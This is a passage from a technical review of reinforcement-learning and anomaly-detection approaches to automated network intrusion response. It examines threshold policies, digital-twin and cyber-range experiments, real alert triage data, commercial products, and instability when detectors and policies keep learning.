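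Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler of KTH in Stockholm studied the general problem, and their work forms the basis of a doctoral thesis, Hammar (2024), *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*. They treat defence as optimal stopping. At each step the defender either continues to watch or "stops", which here means taking a defensive action such as blocking traffic at the gateway. The defender can stop up to L times. In one version of the model, the rewards are

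r(s, continue) = R_sla + s × R_int / L

r(s, stop) = s × R_st / L

where s is 1 during an intrusion and 0 otherwise. R_sla is a positive reward for keeping the service running, R_int is the (negative) loss from an intrusion, and R_st is a positive reward for acting against one. A stop when there is no intrusion earns nothing and gives up R_sla, which is its availability cost.

The best policy in this model is to stop when the belief b exceeds a threshold. With a single stop, the expected reward for stopping is b × R_st, which is a straight line in b. The best expected reward for continuing is a convex function of b (it bends upwards), because a defender who is surer either way can choose better. A convex curve can lie below a straight line on only one interval. If stopping is right when an intrusion is certain, that interval extends to b = 1, so the defender should always stop above a single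 threshold and continue below it. With several stops, each has its own threshold.

This makes the learning problem much smaller, because the training algorithm has to find only L thresholds rather than the thousands of parameters in a neural network. One method, SPSA, repeatedly tries a small random change to all the thresholds and the opposite change, compares the rewards, and moves the thresholds towards the better result. Unlike most learned policies, the thresholds also give rules that an auditor can read, such as "block the gateway when the belief passes 60%".

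### Fitting alert distributions in CSLE

A threshold on belief is only as good as the belief, so the defender needs to know how many alerts to expect with and without an intrusion. Hammar (2026), in *CSLE*, presents an open-source platform that measures this. It works in a loop:

1. CSLE builds a virtual copy of the network, called a digital twin, which runs the same software as the real one.
2. Simulated clients use the services while scripted attackers scan hosts, guess passwords and exploit known flaws.
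3. The platform records alerts and other measurements and fits a statistical model to them.
4. A policy trains in a fast simulator based on that model.
5. The policy then defends the digital twin, and if it does badly the loop starts again with more data.

The simulator is necessary because one action can take minutes in the twin but milliseconds in simulation.

In one of four tasks, the defender protects a network of 31 hosts behind a public gateway by blocking or redirecting traffic. The task shows how to connect alerts to a policy, but it doesn't test an anomaly detector because its detector, Snort, uses signature-based rules.

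For the version of this task in which the attacker adapts to the defence, Hammar counted Snort alerts, weighted by priority, in 23,000 intervals of 30 seconds, or about eight days. He then fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves, to the counts for each condition, with one curve for normal operation and three for intrusions. Most of the probability in both distributions lies between 0 and 5,000, but the intrusion distribution also has a substantial share at higher values. A very high count is therefore strong evidence of an intrusion, but the counts in many intervals are weak evidence either way. A version with a fixed attacker used 21,000 samples of three separate counts: severe alerts, warnings and login attempts.

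The learned policies did almost as well in the digital twin as in the simulator. In the twin, they also clearly beat two fixed rules, one that blocked traffic when the belief passed 75% and one that restored a component whenever Snort raised an alert of medium priority or higher. This is good evidence that a policy can move from a simulator to real software. Most of the simulators in the previous section offer no such evidence. However, the twin used for testing also supplied the simulator's data, and the attacks came from the same predefined list, so a small gap is partly to be expected. Hammar did not test the policies on a production network, for safety and operational reasons.

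The 75% rule is itself a threshold on belief, which is the right kind of policy for the fixed attacker. Beating it shows that training can find a better threshold than 75% for this task, but not that learning beats a well-chosen threshold.

The model also assumes that, given the true state of the network, the alerts in one interval are independent of those in the next. Real attacks and maintenance jobs tend to produce alerts in clusters, so the beliefs may be too extreme.

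Intrusions are very frequent in the model with the fixed attacker, where one has a 1% chance of starting at each step and the average wait is 50 minutes. For a firm that expects one intrusion a year, the chance per step is about one in a million, or roughly 10,000 times lower. A defender starting from that lower probability would need almost six more independent alerts, each multiplying the odds of an intrusion by five, to reach the same belief.

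Hammar did examine what happens when the model is wrong. He proved that the difference between a policy's expected reward in the simulator and in the real system is at most

αγβ / (1 − γ)²

where α measures the error in the simulator's transition probabilities, β is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step and γ is the discount factor. The bound gives little reassurance in practice. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, an α of just 0.01 allows a difference of 99β, while the total discounted reward can never exceed 100β.

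Hammar calls the bound conservative and also ran an experiment, in which he changed the attacker's chance of success in the simulator but left it at 1% in the twin. The simulator's predictions of performance became noticeably wrong, yet the policies trained in it did about as well in the twin as before. A somewhat inaccurate model can apparently still lead to a good policy, but the firm shouldn't trust its forecast of how well that policy will do. (Hammar and Stadler's later work on online learning lets the defender revise the model while it operates.)

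### Hybrid designs and unfamiliar traffic

*Design of an Autonomous Cyber Defence Agent using Hybrid AI models* (Loevenich, Adler and Lopes, 2024) proposes a defender for critical networks that connect to untrusted infrastructure. The defender monitors and acts within one segment of a protected network, and it combines a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning with a language model and rule-based models. None of these three parts is an unsupervised anomaly detector, so the design is evidence for combining several kinds of AI rather than for the two-layer system this report examines. According to *COHORT* (2026), a 2025 system by the same group is one of several defenders that contain attacks in simulators, SOAR platforms and cyber ranges. Most other defensive systems either run in abstract simulators or follow playbooks.

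Loevenich, Adler and Lopes have since helped to build a more realistic training network, described in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026). It emulates a small enterprise with five users and two hosts that an attacker already controls. The network has an interface for response policies, but the researchers have so far tested only a detector, a supervised classifier trained on labelled flows to tell harmless traffic from four stages of an attack.

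The classifier reached an F1 of 0.88 on traffic like that in its training data. F1 fell to 0.27 on a version of the network in which browsers kept trying to send usage data to an outside service, although the attack was the same. Each attempt produced a harmless failed address lookup, and these lookups made up about 216,000 of 238,000 flows. A policy that relied on this classifier would have received bad information because of a browser setting.

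A novelty check is meant to catch situations that differ too much from the learned policy's training data. When it finds one, it passes the decision to a cautious fallback, such as a short list of mild, reversible actions, or to a person. The check can use an isolation forest or an autoencoder, as the detector does, but it is trained on the situations in the policy's training data instead of on normal network activity. An intrusion may be very unusual for the network yet familiar to a policy trained on thousands of them. A new server may soon look normal to the detector even though the policy's training data included nothing like it.

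A novelty check would have easily caught the browser example, since UDP, which carried the lookups, rose from 20% of flows to 90%. But the same experiments show that an unfamiliar situation is not always a problem. In another version of the network, realistic delays between actions cut the share of malicious flows from 9.2% to 1.5%, yet the classifier's F1 fell only to 0.82. A novelty check that reacted to every change of this size would often take over from a detector that was still working well.

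The opposite error, in which the check misses an attacker who stays close to familiar patterns, is more dangerous because the policy acts with no warning that it is wrong. In the second CAGE challenge, a check could plausibly have flagged the altered Meander attacker, whose behaviour was apparently new to the policy. It might have missed the swap of two servers, because each input on its own could still have looked familiar.

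Calling a person also has limits. A check that hands 1% of 30-second steps to a person would call someone 29 times a day, including at night. Some intruders move faster than anyone can answer a call, so the fallback must be able to contain an attack on its own until someone responds.

### A comparison on real alerts

Most of the evidence so far comes from emulated networks, but *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) used alerts from a working security team at an Indonesian telecoms operator with more than 100 million subscribers. Ghifiardi and Rachman compared three methods for triage, which means choosing the alerts that deserve an analyst's time. They trained the methods on 270 days of alerts and tested them on 74,909 alerts from the following 90 days, all of which analysts had judged to be threats or benign.

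Many alerts had identical features, so the test set contained only 503 distinct patterns. The researchers therefore ranked groups of identical alerts, and at their main setting each method selected its top 32 groups. The table gives the share of each selection that was benign and each method's AUC. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen threat above a randomly chosen benign alert, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

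| Method | Input | Benign share at the main setting | AUC over all alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO policy | 128 numbers that summarise the alert | 0.000 | 0.488 |
| Autoencoder | 7 hand-made features | 0.007 | 0.715 |
| Isolation forest | The same 7 features | 0.041 | 0.713 |

The methods chose almost entirely different groups. Overlap, measured as the number of groups that two methods both selected divided by the number that at least one selected, was 0.007 for the policy and the isolation forest, 0.089 for the policy and the autoencoder, and zero for the two anomaly detectors. Ghifiardi and Rachman call this low overlap "coverage insurance", because one method may still catch an attacker who evades another.

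There are several reasons to doubt these results, which would otherwise be a good argument for using a detector and a policy together. One of the seven features was the category that the firm's existing alert system had given each alert, and this feature alone predicted the analysts' verdicts with an AUC of 0.995. Without it, both anomaly detectors performed worse than chance, and the benign share of their selections rose to 0.884 for the isolation forest and 0.867 for the autoencoder. The detectors' success therefore came mostly from the existing system's classification.

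The policy's AUC of 0.488 means that its overall ranking of the alerts was close to random. Ghifiardi and Rachman say they trained it to keep benign alerts out of its selection, not to rank every alert. But when they ranked alerts individually instead of in groups, 80% of the policy's top 50 were benign, which they attribute to arbitrary tie-breaking. In a further analysis, only 28.6% of the alerts that the policy alone selected were threats, compared with 50.3% of the whole test set, so random selection would be expected to find threats at a higher rate.

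A follow-up study raises a more basic problem with the headline figures. The researchers gave analysts 3,027 alerts from the policy's top 32 groups, excluding any that the isolation forest had also selected. According to the original verdicts, 43.3% of these were threats and about 57% were benign, which is hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 0.000.

Low overlap is also weak evidence that two methods complement each other. They can disagree because each finds threats that the other misses, or because one of them is choosing badly. The two anomaly detectors had the same inputs but overlapped less with each other than either did with the policy, so low overlap is not specific to combining detection with reinforcement learning, and a firm might get the same variety from two cheap detectors.

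The autoencoder was not fully unsupervised either, since it learned only from alerts that analysts had confirmed as benign. Few firms have hundreds of thousands of past verdicts to choose from. When the researchers applied both anomaly detectors to alerts from a government health agency without retraining them, the AUC fell to about 0.47. The agency's system recorded different information, and several of the seven features had no proper equivalent.

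The three methods ran side by side, so the policy never received an anomaly score. The study also treated each alert as a separate decision, so the policy's choices had no effect on later alerts. A direct test of a two-layer defender would train the same policy with and without the detector's scores, run both versions against the same attacks, and compare the damage and the loss of availability.

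## Tests of automated response on realistic networks

No one seems to have published a test on a realistic network that runs the same response policy with and without an anomaly detector. The closest tests supply a learned policy with imperfect alerts from another source and measure how well the policy performs with them. Few such tests exist, and in the largest, taking no action was sometimes the best automated defence.

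### A Swedish network of 37 machines

Nyberg and colleagues ran their test on Crate, a cyber range owned by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. They built a network of 37 virtual machines for a fictional organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salary records. Software simulated employees exchanging emails, opening files and visiting internal websites on a schedule, and occasionally an administrator logging in to other machines remotely.

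An automated attack tool called Lore started from one host and had two hours, about as long as it needs to reach its goals when no one defends the network. In its focused mode, Lore targeted only machines on the fastest route to the payroll server. It chose targets more randomly in its exploring mode and could use more kinds of attack.

Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut down a host, block traffic between a host and the other parts of the network, or wait. It had no command for reversing either action. The researchers compared four automated defenders:

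- one that did nothing
- a hand-written rule that responded to every alert about a host
- a learned policy trained in a simulator where every alert was correct
- the same kind of policy trained with noisy alerts, where each possible attack step had a 1% chance of a false alert and a 1% chance of a missed one

Both learned policies trained for 2 million simulated steps, and the attackers, starting points and network layouts varied between episodes. The results come from 134 two-hour episodes on the virtual machines.

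### What an attack and a response cost

An outside party rated each type of host from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The cost of one step is

cost = sum of (C + I) over compromised hosts + sum of A over hosts shut down + sum of A/2 over blocked hosts

and the score is minus the total over the episode. A host counts as compromised from the moment Lore can run commands on it with administrator-level rights.

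An employee's machine has C = 2, I = 5 and A = 5, so the penalty per step is 7 points if it is compromised, 5 if it is shut down and 2.5 if it is blocked. If either response is certain to prevent a compromise, and the attacker could not use the machine to reach others, shutting it down is worthwhile only when the probability of compromise is above 71%, and blocking it only when the probability is above 36%. For the file server (C = 2, I = 2, A = 4), a shutdown and a compromise carry the same penalty, so a shutdown is worthwhile only if it also protects other machines.

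A defender loses the same number of points for a response whether the alert was true or false, and it keeps losing points until the episode ends. If it shuts down one employee's machine at the start, it loses about 1,200 points over the 240 steps.

### How alerts reached the policy

Wazuh, an open-source monitoring system, collected logs from the hosts and raised an alert when an entry matched a rule. The researchers added 586 rules from a public collection to its standard set and assigned the rules to 11 attack steps, such as an attempt to exploit a software flaw. When an alert included a host, a user or an address, their software stored the alert as a fact in a database, for example that someone had tried to exploit a flaw on the file server. The database also held each host's ratings and connections, and the responses so far.

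The policy was a graph neural network that read this database as a set of linked objects. It saw each object's type but not its name, so engineers could add or remove hosts without retraining it. In some episodes the researchers removed machines chosen from a list of three, and this had no significant effect on any defender's score. This was an easy test, though, because the focused attacker targeted none of the three.

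Detection was therefore rule-based. No part of the system learned a profile of normal behaviour, and the policy received no anomaly scores. The researchers assigned the rules after recording a week of activity by Lore and the simulated users, so the attacks were not new to the detector. The study tests how a policy performs with imperfect alerts, but not whether an anomaly detector would produce better or worse ones.

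The researchers gave priority to catching attacks over avoiding false alarms, so some alerts were false. They measured how often this happened by running the network with no attacker. False alerts for an average type of attack step appeared in 1.7% of the 30-second time steps without simulated users and in 3.3% with them. The higher rate amounts to about eight false alerts for each type of attack step in two hours.

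### Doing nothing beat every policy against the focused attacker

The table below gives the average scores with simulated users present. Scores closer to zero are better, and the other columns show how much of each loss came from the attack and how much from the responses.

| Defender | Focused attacker: score | Lost to attack | Lost to responses | Exploring attacker: score | Lost to attack | Lost to responses |
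| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing nothing | −2,883 | 2,883 | 0 | −10,875 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Hand-written rule | −9,525 | 1,479 | 8,046 | −12,157 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Policy trained without noise | −13,205 | 1,435 | 11,770 | −14,270 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
| Policy trained with noise | −5,812 | 1,655 | 4,157 | −8,597 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| Human operators | −2,956 | 2,141 | 815 | −2,875 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

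Every automated defender that acted stopped much of the attack. The policy trained without noise stopped the most but had the worst score, because it took so much of the network offline. Its response losses against the focused attacker equal those from keeping about ten of a firm's most important machines switched off for the full two hours.

Only the learned policy trained with noise beat the hand-written rule on total score. The other learned policy did worse than the rule against both attackers, with and without simulated users. The paper's abstract, however, describes the learned policies as more efficient overall than the rule.

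Against the exploring attacker, even the better policy's lead of 2,278 over doing nothing is uncertain. Its scores had a standard deviation of 4,745. If the 134 episodes were spread evenly, each average comes from about eight episodes, which gives a standard error of roughly 1,700. A similar lead without simulated users (−7,779 against −11,020) makes pure chance less likely, but the benefit could be much smaller or larger than the table shows.

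### Why false alerts matter so much

Against the focused attacker, the policy trained with noise scored −3,214 without simulated users and −5,812 with them. Practically all of the decline came from responding to the users' normal work. The policy's losses to the attack hardly changed (1,673 without users and 1,655 with them), while its response losses rose from 1,541 to 4,157.

The policy trained without noise had not encountered false alerts before the test, so it had not learned to discount them. When users were present, its response losses more than doubled, from 5,491 to 11,770, and its losses to the attack rose from 816 to 1,435. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that Lore gained time while the policy was responding to false alerts. This is plausible because the policy can take only one action every 30 seconds.

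Simulated users made much less difference against the exploring attacker, lowering the active defenders' scores by 5% to 14%. In this mode, Lore itself scans employees' machines and tries to connect to them, even when it cannot take them over. The resulting alerts are genuine, but they lead to the same responses as false ones, and those responses lower the defenders' scores.

Training with some noise clearly helped, but the noise rate in training was 1%, and the measured rate of false alerts with users present was more than three times as high. The researchers did not test a policy trained at the measured rate, which might have done better still.

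The form of the input may also have contributed. A defender that tracks the probability that a host is compromised lowers its estimate after a quiet half hour. This system kept each alert in its database as a fact and queried the policy only when the database changed, so quiet periods could not count as evidence that an alert had been false.

### The human operators

Five people with experience of log analysis did the same job with the same two actions, three against the focused attacker and two against the exploring one. Against the exploring attacker, they lost about a quarter as much as a defender that did nothing. Against the focused attacker, they averaged slightly worse than doing nothing, and only one of the three did better, scoring −2,372.

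The operators scored well because they acted rarely and mostly ignored false alerts, so their responses lost them 815 points, compared with 4,157 for the best policy. They were not especially good at stopping Lore. Against the focused attacker, they lost more to the attack than any of the active automated defenders did.

The operators also had better information than the policy, which received only the attack step that the researchers had assigned to each alert. The operators could read the alerts themselves in Wazuh's dashboard and dismiss one caused by, for example, a colleague opening a remote desktop session, whereas the policy had no such detail to learn from. This difference in input may explain some of the gap between people and policies. Five people are also too few to estimate reliably how well human operators perform.

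### What goes wrong on real machines

Nyberg and colleagues list the problems they met while running the experiments, several of which would not have occurred in a simulator. The first version of the blocking action cut a host off from the rest of the network, including the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on a suspicious host it had blocked. The simulated employees could originally switch machines on, as real employees can, and they kept restarting hosts that the defender had shut down. The researchers also had to drop an action that removed user accounts, because Lore mostly took over the main administrator account, and removing that account broke the machine.

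Some commands never ran, for instance because Wazuh's queues were full, but the software recorded every response as successful. Shutdown commands are hard to verify because a host that has stopped responding may be switched off or may have some other problem.

Two faults lasted for the whole evaluation. The host where Lore started was supposed to run Wazuh's monitoring software but did not, so the defender could not see or act on it and could never fully remove Lore. One attack step, an attempt to reach other parts of the network, never matched any alert. The policies had trained in a simulator where the defender could see this step and shut the attacker out completely.

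The most instructive fault was in the attacker, Lore, which did not work properly for several rounds while the researchers thought their defenders were blocking it. They discovered the fault only when a defender that does nothing also did very well. After that, they began each day with an undefended attack to confirm that Lore still worked. Any test of automated response needs this control, and a firm trialling a product can run it too.

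The Swedish faults include both kinds of error that Hicks and colleagues blame for the gap between simulators and real networks. The missing monitoring software made the real network differ from the simulated one, and the assumption that every command succeeds was an error in the learning task. Another problem is that CybORG, the simulator behind most published scores, lacks the range of actions that human defenders have, according to *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025).

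Learned attackers have faced the same gap. *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence* (Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap, 2025), a review of 55 publications, describes an experiment in which researchers trained attackers in CybORG and then ran them on emulated machines. Most still worked, but the rest probably failed because they had adapted too closely to the simulator, where observations arrive in discrete steps instead of continuously.

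### Smaller emulated networks

Nyberg and colleagues also review five earlier studies that both trained and tested learned response policies on emulated networks. All five used fewer than ten hosts. (The review leaves out Hammar's digital twin, which had 31.)

Iturbe and colleagues used four virtual hosts and a digital measurement system. They gave the policy 13 types of action, including disabling hosts, signing out users and deleting files, and an automated tool carried out the attack. Unlike the Swedish team, they trained on the emulated network itself. This avoids problems caused by differences between a simulator and the machines, but training took a long time even on a network this small. The network had no users apart from the attacker, and the study does not mention false alerts. In the Swedish test, users and false alerts determined whether a policy was tolerable or very harmful.

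Le and colleagues, and later Kyriakopoulos and colleagues, used five hosts. Their policies received a list showing which steps of a known attack path the attacker had completed and which defences were on. Hughes, McLaughlin and Sezer used four hosts, scripted attacks and seven types of action, and Reaney, McLaughlin and Grant applied almost the same method to an aircraft scenario. In the last two studies, the policy received only totals, such as the number of alerts across the network, which did not show where an alert had come from.

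All five studies also assumed a fixed network, so their policies would need retraining whenever the firm added a server. The studies show that a learned policy can issue commands to real operating systems and interrupt an attack, but they provide little evidence of how such a policy would behave in an office.

### The British defence programme

Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a British programme that ended in March 2025, was the largest known effort to move learned policies onto realistic systems. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, paid for it. The engineering firm Frazer-Nash led the work on defenders, and the defence company QinetiQ built test environments and evaluated the results. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) reports more than 100 contracted tasks and over £20 million of research funding.

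Its best-known demonstration involved the system that manages a warship's machinery. The companies BMT and ADSP used a simulator of such a system to train several policies to work together, with separate actions for containing an infection, removing it and restoring the affected machine. They then installed the policies on Dstl's replica of a Royal Navy platform management system. Dstl wrote software that connected the policies to the replica and reduced the differences from the simulator. Frazer-Nash believes this was a world first for military industrial control systems and describes it that way in its announcement *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025).

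Neither document reports how the policies performed. They give no figures for attacks stopped, false alarms or time offline, and they don't compare the policies with a simple rule or with doing nothing. The demonstration is good evidence that engineers can connect a learned policy to this kind of equipment, but it does not yet show that a ship would be safer with one. Some of the work was classified, so unpublished results may exist.

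Another ARCD project put a "cyber first aid" policy on a system that included a small wheeled robot, and the policy responded to a real attack from start to finish. The developers later moved it to a Dstl drone. Frazer-Nash reports successful integration in the first field trials, but this again doesn't show how well the policy defended the drone. The newsletter also announces a five-day exercise in which human attackers would test one of the other defenders, but it was published before there were any results.

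The programme produced a sensible way of evaluating defenders. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes tests of policies that other companies had trained. The evaluators set separate goals for each type of network user and measured whether users could still achieve their missions, first with no attack or defence, then under attack, and then with the policy trying to restore the network. They also ran the policy without an attack, which directly measures the harm its false alarms cause.

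QinetiQ first tested the policies in a simulator called PrimAITE, then moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a more realistic cyber range. This revealed differences in how the two environments were configured, and QinetiQ concluded that more varied training could make the policies more robust. QinetiQ reports no scores. Hicks and colleagues, citing an account from inside the programme, say the transfer had some success but was a significant engineering challenge. QinetiQ was independent of the companies that trained the policies, but it was part of the same programme and had developed the test environments.

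### A policy on a military vehicle

A Norwegian test had the most realistic hardware and one of the simplest tasks. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (Madsen, Grov and colleagues, 2024) put learned policies on a Milrem THeMIS, an unmanned tracked vehicle that Ukraine uses to evacuate casualties and clear routes. The simulated attacker switched a component such as the brake or the generator on or off, and the policy had to switch it back so that the vehicle could reach its destination in time. The researchers assumed that something else had already detected the attack.

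The policies were trained in a very simple simulator, one type in under half a minute and the other in about 23 minutes. They then controlled the vehicle's own simulator and finally the vehicle. The commands worked, but the vehicle lurched between accelerating and braking because attacks and responses followed each other faster than its tracks could react. The simple simulator did not include this delay in the tracks.

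Madsen and colleagues consider the trial a success, and it did show that the commands could get through. But they did not measure how often the real vehicle completed its mission, and in the simple simulator they compared the policies only with random actions. A rule that switched any altered component back to its normal state might have done equally well.

### Commercial products

Several security companies already sell software that learns normal behaviour and responds automatically. One of the best-known products comes from the British company Darktrace, which says its software learns a "pattern of life" for each user and device without labelled attacks. When a device departs from its pattern, the software can block the unusual connections and leave the usual ones alone. Customers can choose to have a person approve each action first. This is close to the two-layer defender, although a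 commercial detector can trigger responses without a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

The central claim for such products is that they contain attacks within seconds while normal work continues. No published independent study seems to test both parts of this claim on a working company network. Such a study would have to report how many harmless events triggered a response, how long those responses kept people from working, and what would have happened without the product.

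Vendors' customer stories and counts of blocked threats cannot fill the gap, because a vendor can truthfully report how much its product blocks and leave out the total cost. The Swedish policy trained without noise stopped more of the attack than any other automated defender but had the highest total cost among them.

There is some independent evidence on related questions. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, re-enacts the methods of known hacking groups against commercial security products and publishes what each product detected or blocked. The results are useful for comparing products, but re-enacting documented methods is a weak test of whether a learned profile can catch something new. The protection software on AISI's Zero Energy range did not stop the two strongest models, but AISI designed that test to measure attackers rather than security products.

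Testing a commercial product properly is also difficult. Products that protect individual machines log events for analysts, and these logs may leave out what a researcher needs to measure. The products also act automatically, so a researcher who adds a learned policy has to work out whether the product or the policy stopped the attack. This automatic behaviour can change during a test, making runs from before and after the change incomparable.

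A firm considering such a product can still run a small trial by setting the software to only recommend actions for a month and counting how many recommendations would have interrupted legitimate work. For the forty-laptop firm, that count would be more informative than any published figure, though it would not show how many real attacks the software would catch.

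## Instability when the detector and the policy keep learning

A defender that stops learning once installed becomes less accurate as the network changes, but one that keeps learning can forget old attacks, react to chance fluctuations, or gradually come to treat much normal traffic as suspicious. Researchers have measured several of these failures in a detector or a policy alone, but rarely in the two together.

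### How a fixed defender decays

Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, separate two kinds of change. In data drift, the same behaviours continue but become more or less common, as when half of a firm's staff start working from home. In concept drift in their narrow sense, the behaviours themselves change. New backup software might copy whole folders to an outside server at night, as an intruder would. The second kind is harder to notice, because the overall statistics of the traffic may hardly move. Both make an earlier model less accurate, so many researchers call both concept drift. (An attacker can also cause drift on purpose.)

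*AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) trained unsupervised detectors on Kyoto University traffic from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on traffic from later years, through 2015. Performance fell as the time between the training and test data grew. On traffic from 2014 and 2015, every detector did worse than chance, apparently because the later attacks resembled the earlier normal traffic. The traffic came from honeypots, decoy machines that attract attackers, and about 90% of it was malicious, so a detector on an office network may degrade at a different rate.

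Performance can also decay quickly. In *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a supervised classifier on one month of traffic from an internet provider. Its F1 was 0.96 for July and 0.687 for August. They also report a fall from 0.99 to 0.61 between CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, but this is weaker evidence of decay over time because the later dataset came from a network with 420 victim machines instead of 10. In practice, decay often leads to many false alarms. According to *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), even subtle shifts in harmless traffic can sharply increase them.

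Response policies also decay when the network changes. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) changed the layout of the network in the second CAGE challenge halfway through an episode. A PPO policy trained only on the original layout received the lowest possible reward from then on. A policy trained on eight layouts performed almost as well after the change, but the new layout was one of those eight.

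Choosing inputs that change slowly can reduce decay. Michel and colleagues selected features that stayed stable over time, many of them based on which machines connect to which. On their own measure of how much detection performance remains at the end of the test, these features scored 0.60, compared with 0.38 for ordinary flow features. Stable features delay the need for updates but don't remove it.

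### Forgetting

A model that learns only from recent data can lose the ability to recognise an attack it once detected reliably. Knapińska and Furdek (2026), in *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*, measured this on recordings from a laboratory optical network. They presented six attacks on the fibre, such as jamming, one after another and then repeated the sequence. A small neural network that stopped learning after the first attack recognised that attack when it returned but missed the other five. A neural network updated after every 100 readings learned each attack, but its accuracy dropped again whenever an old one returned.

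One remedy is to store readings from past attacks. When accuracy on a batch falls below 90%, the software replaces harmless readings with stored attack readings until attacks make up half the batch, then updates the model. Accuracy recovered 13.5 batches sooner on average, which is more than 22 hours at the original recording rate of one reading a minute. But average accuracy was only about 1% higher, and the method relies on the operator later finding and labelling the attacks that the model missed.

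An unsupervised detector can forget rare legitimate events, although it has no learned attacks to forget. If it learns from the last 14 days of traffic, a monthly maintenance job will have dropped out of the profile by the time it runs again. The same remedy should work here, using stored records of past maintenance jobs instead of stored attacks.

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* reports that, in the second CAGE challenge, policies retrained against attackers with new actions defended better against those attackers and stayed robust against the original ones. The result is encouraging, but robustness to the original attackers is easy to check in a simulator, where they are always available, and can't be checked this way on a live network.

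### Chasing noise

A detector that retrains at every sign of change will often be reacting to chance. Barrett, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FIRCE*, use a conformal check to decide when traffic has changed enough to justify retraining. Their detector is a supervised classifier that gives each flow a probability of being an attack. The check first computes how strange the flow is:

s = 1 − (probability of the label that the classifier chose)

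It then compares s with the scores of n recent flows with the same label:

p = (1 + number of those scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

If n is 99 and two of the earlier flows were at least as strange as the new one, p is 3/100, or 0.03. Like an anomaly score, p measures only rarity. When low-confidence results suggest drift, FIRCE retrains the classifier on a rolling store of recent labelled flows and recalculates the comparison scores.

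A drift check on a single flow can produce a false alarm if that flow is unusual, while a check on a thousand flows may detect real drift late. FIRCE adjusts the number of flows per check automatically. It halves the number when the smoothed share of checks that find drift rises above 20% and increases it when the share falls below 5%.

The researchers tested the system on recordings from ten household devices, with flooding attacks including one type that was not in the original training data. They trained the classifier on earlier recordings from the same devices or on one of two public datasets.

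| Training data | Flows per check | Recalibrations | F1 | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same ten devices | 1 | 172 | 0.9981 | 3.8 hours |
| Same ten devices | Adaptive | 2 | 0.9998 | 13 minutes |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1 | 3,133 | 0.9815 | 57 hours |
| UNSW-NB15 | Adaptive | 7 | 0.9861 | 30 minutes |
| CICIDS2018 | 1 | 3 | 0.9861 | 4.9 hours |
| CICIDS2018 | Adaptive | 2 | 0.9811 | 4.6 hours |

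With two of the three training sets, the adaptive version avoided many unnecessary updates and scored slightly higher. With CICIDS2018, single-flow checks triggered only three recalibrations, so there were few to avoid.

These results show how to avoid needless retraining, but they are weak evidence that retraining itself helps. A simpler conformal check never triggered retraining with the first two training sets, and its F1 scores were 0.9999 and 0.9929, slightly better than the adaptive version's. Flooding attacks are also among the easiest to detect. FIRCE needs recent labels every time it retrains, and a firm with an unsupervised detector usually won't have them.

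The check could work without labels if the firm applied it to anomaly scores, but it would show only that the scores had changed, not why. Automatic retraining is right if new accounting software caused the change, but if an intruder caused it, the detector will learn to treat the intrusion as normal.

### Unstable value estimates

A policy needs far more experience than a small firm can supply, which is a reason to reuse old records. Q-learning allows this in principle, but it updates each estimate towards another estimate, and records gathered under an older policy may lack the outcomes needed to correct that second estimate.

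Suppose a very simple learner has one adjustable weight, w. It values a host with one alert at w and a host with two alerts at 2w. The alerts are all harmless, so both true values are zero. The records contain many steps from one alert to two, but nothing after the second alert, because the old policy isolated the host at that point and monitoring stopped. With γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, each replay of such a step changes w to

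w + 0.1 × (0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098w

If w starts at −1, it reaches about −107 after 50 replays, and the learner now rates a single harmless alert as extremely bad. If the records had also shown what happened after the second alert, each of those outcomes would have multiplied w by 0.6, and one for every replayed step would have been enough to pull the estimate back towards zero.

Real policies have thousands of weights, and engineers can make such runaway growth less likely in several ways. PPO largely avoids the problem by collecting a new batch of experience with the current policy before each round of updates. On a live network, however, this requires a constant supply of new experience, including from random trial actions on working machines.

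A policy's learning may become unstable without a clear change in its reward. In *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025), errors in a simulated attacker's value estimates grew six to eight times larger when a defender kept patching the attacker's preferred routes during training. The attacker's reward stayed largely stable. The result may not carry over exactly to a learning defender, but a firm that lets a policy learn in operation should still monitor these errors as well as the reward.

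### Loops between the two layers

Other problems arise only because the detector and the policy each affect what the other learns. The feedback loops described below follow from how the two layers work, but no one seems to have measured them in a running two-layer defender.

Every response changes the traffic the detector learns from. If the policy isolates the file server for two days, forty laptops keep trying to reach it and fail. A detector retrained on those days learns that failed connections are common and large file transfers are rare. When the server returns, ordinary file traffic looks unusual, the alerts start again, and the policy may isolate the server a second time. The firm can break this loop by logging every response and leaving the affected hours out of the training data.

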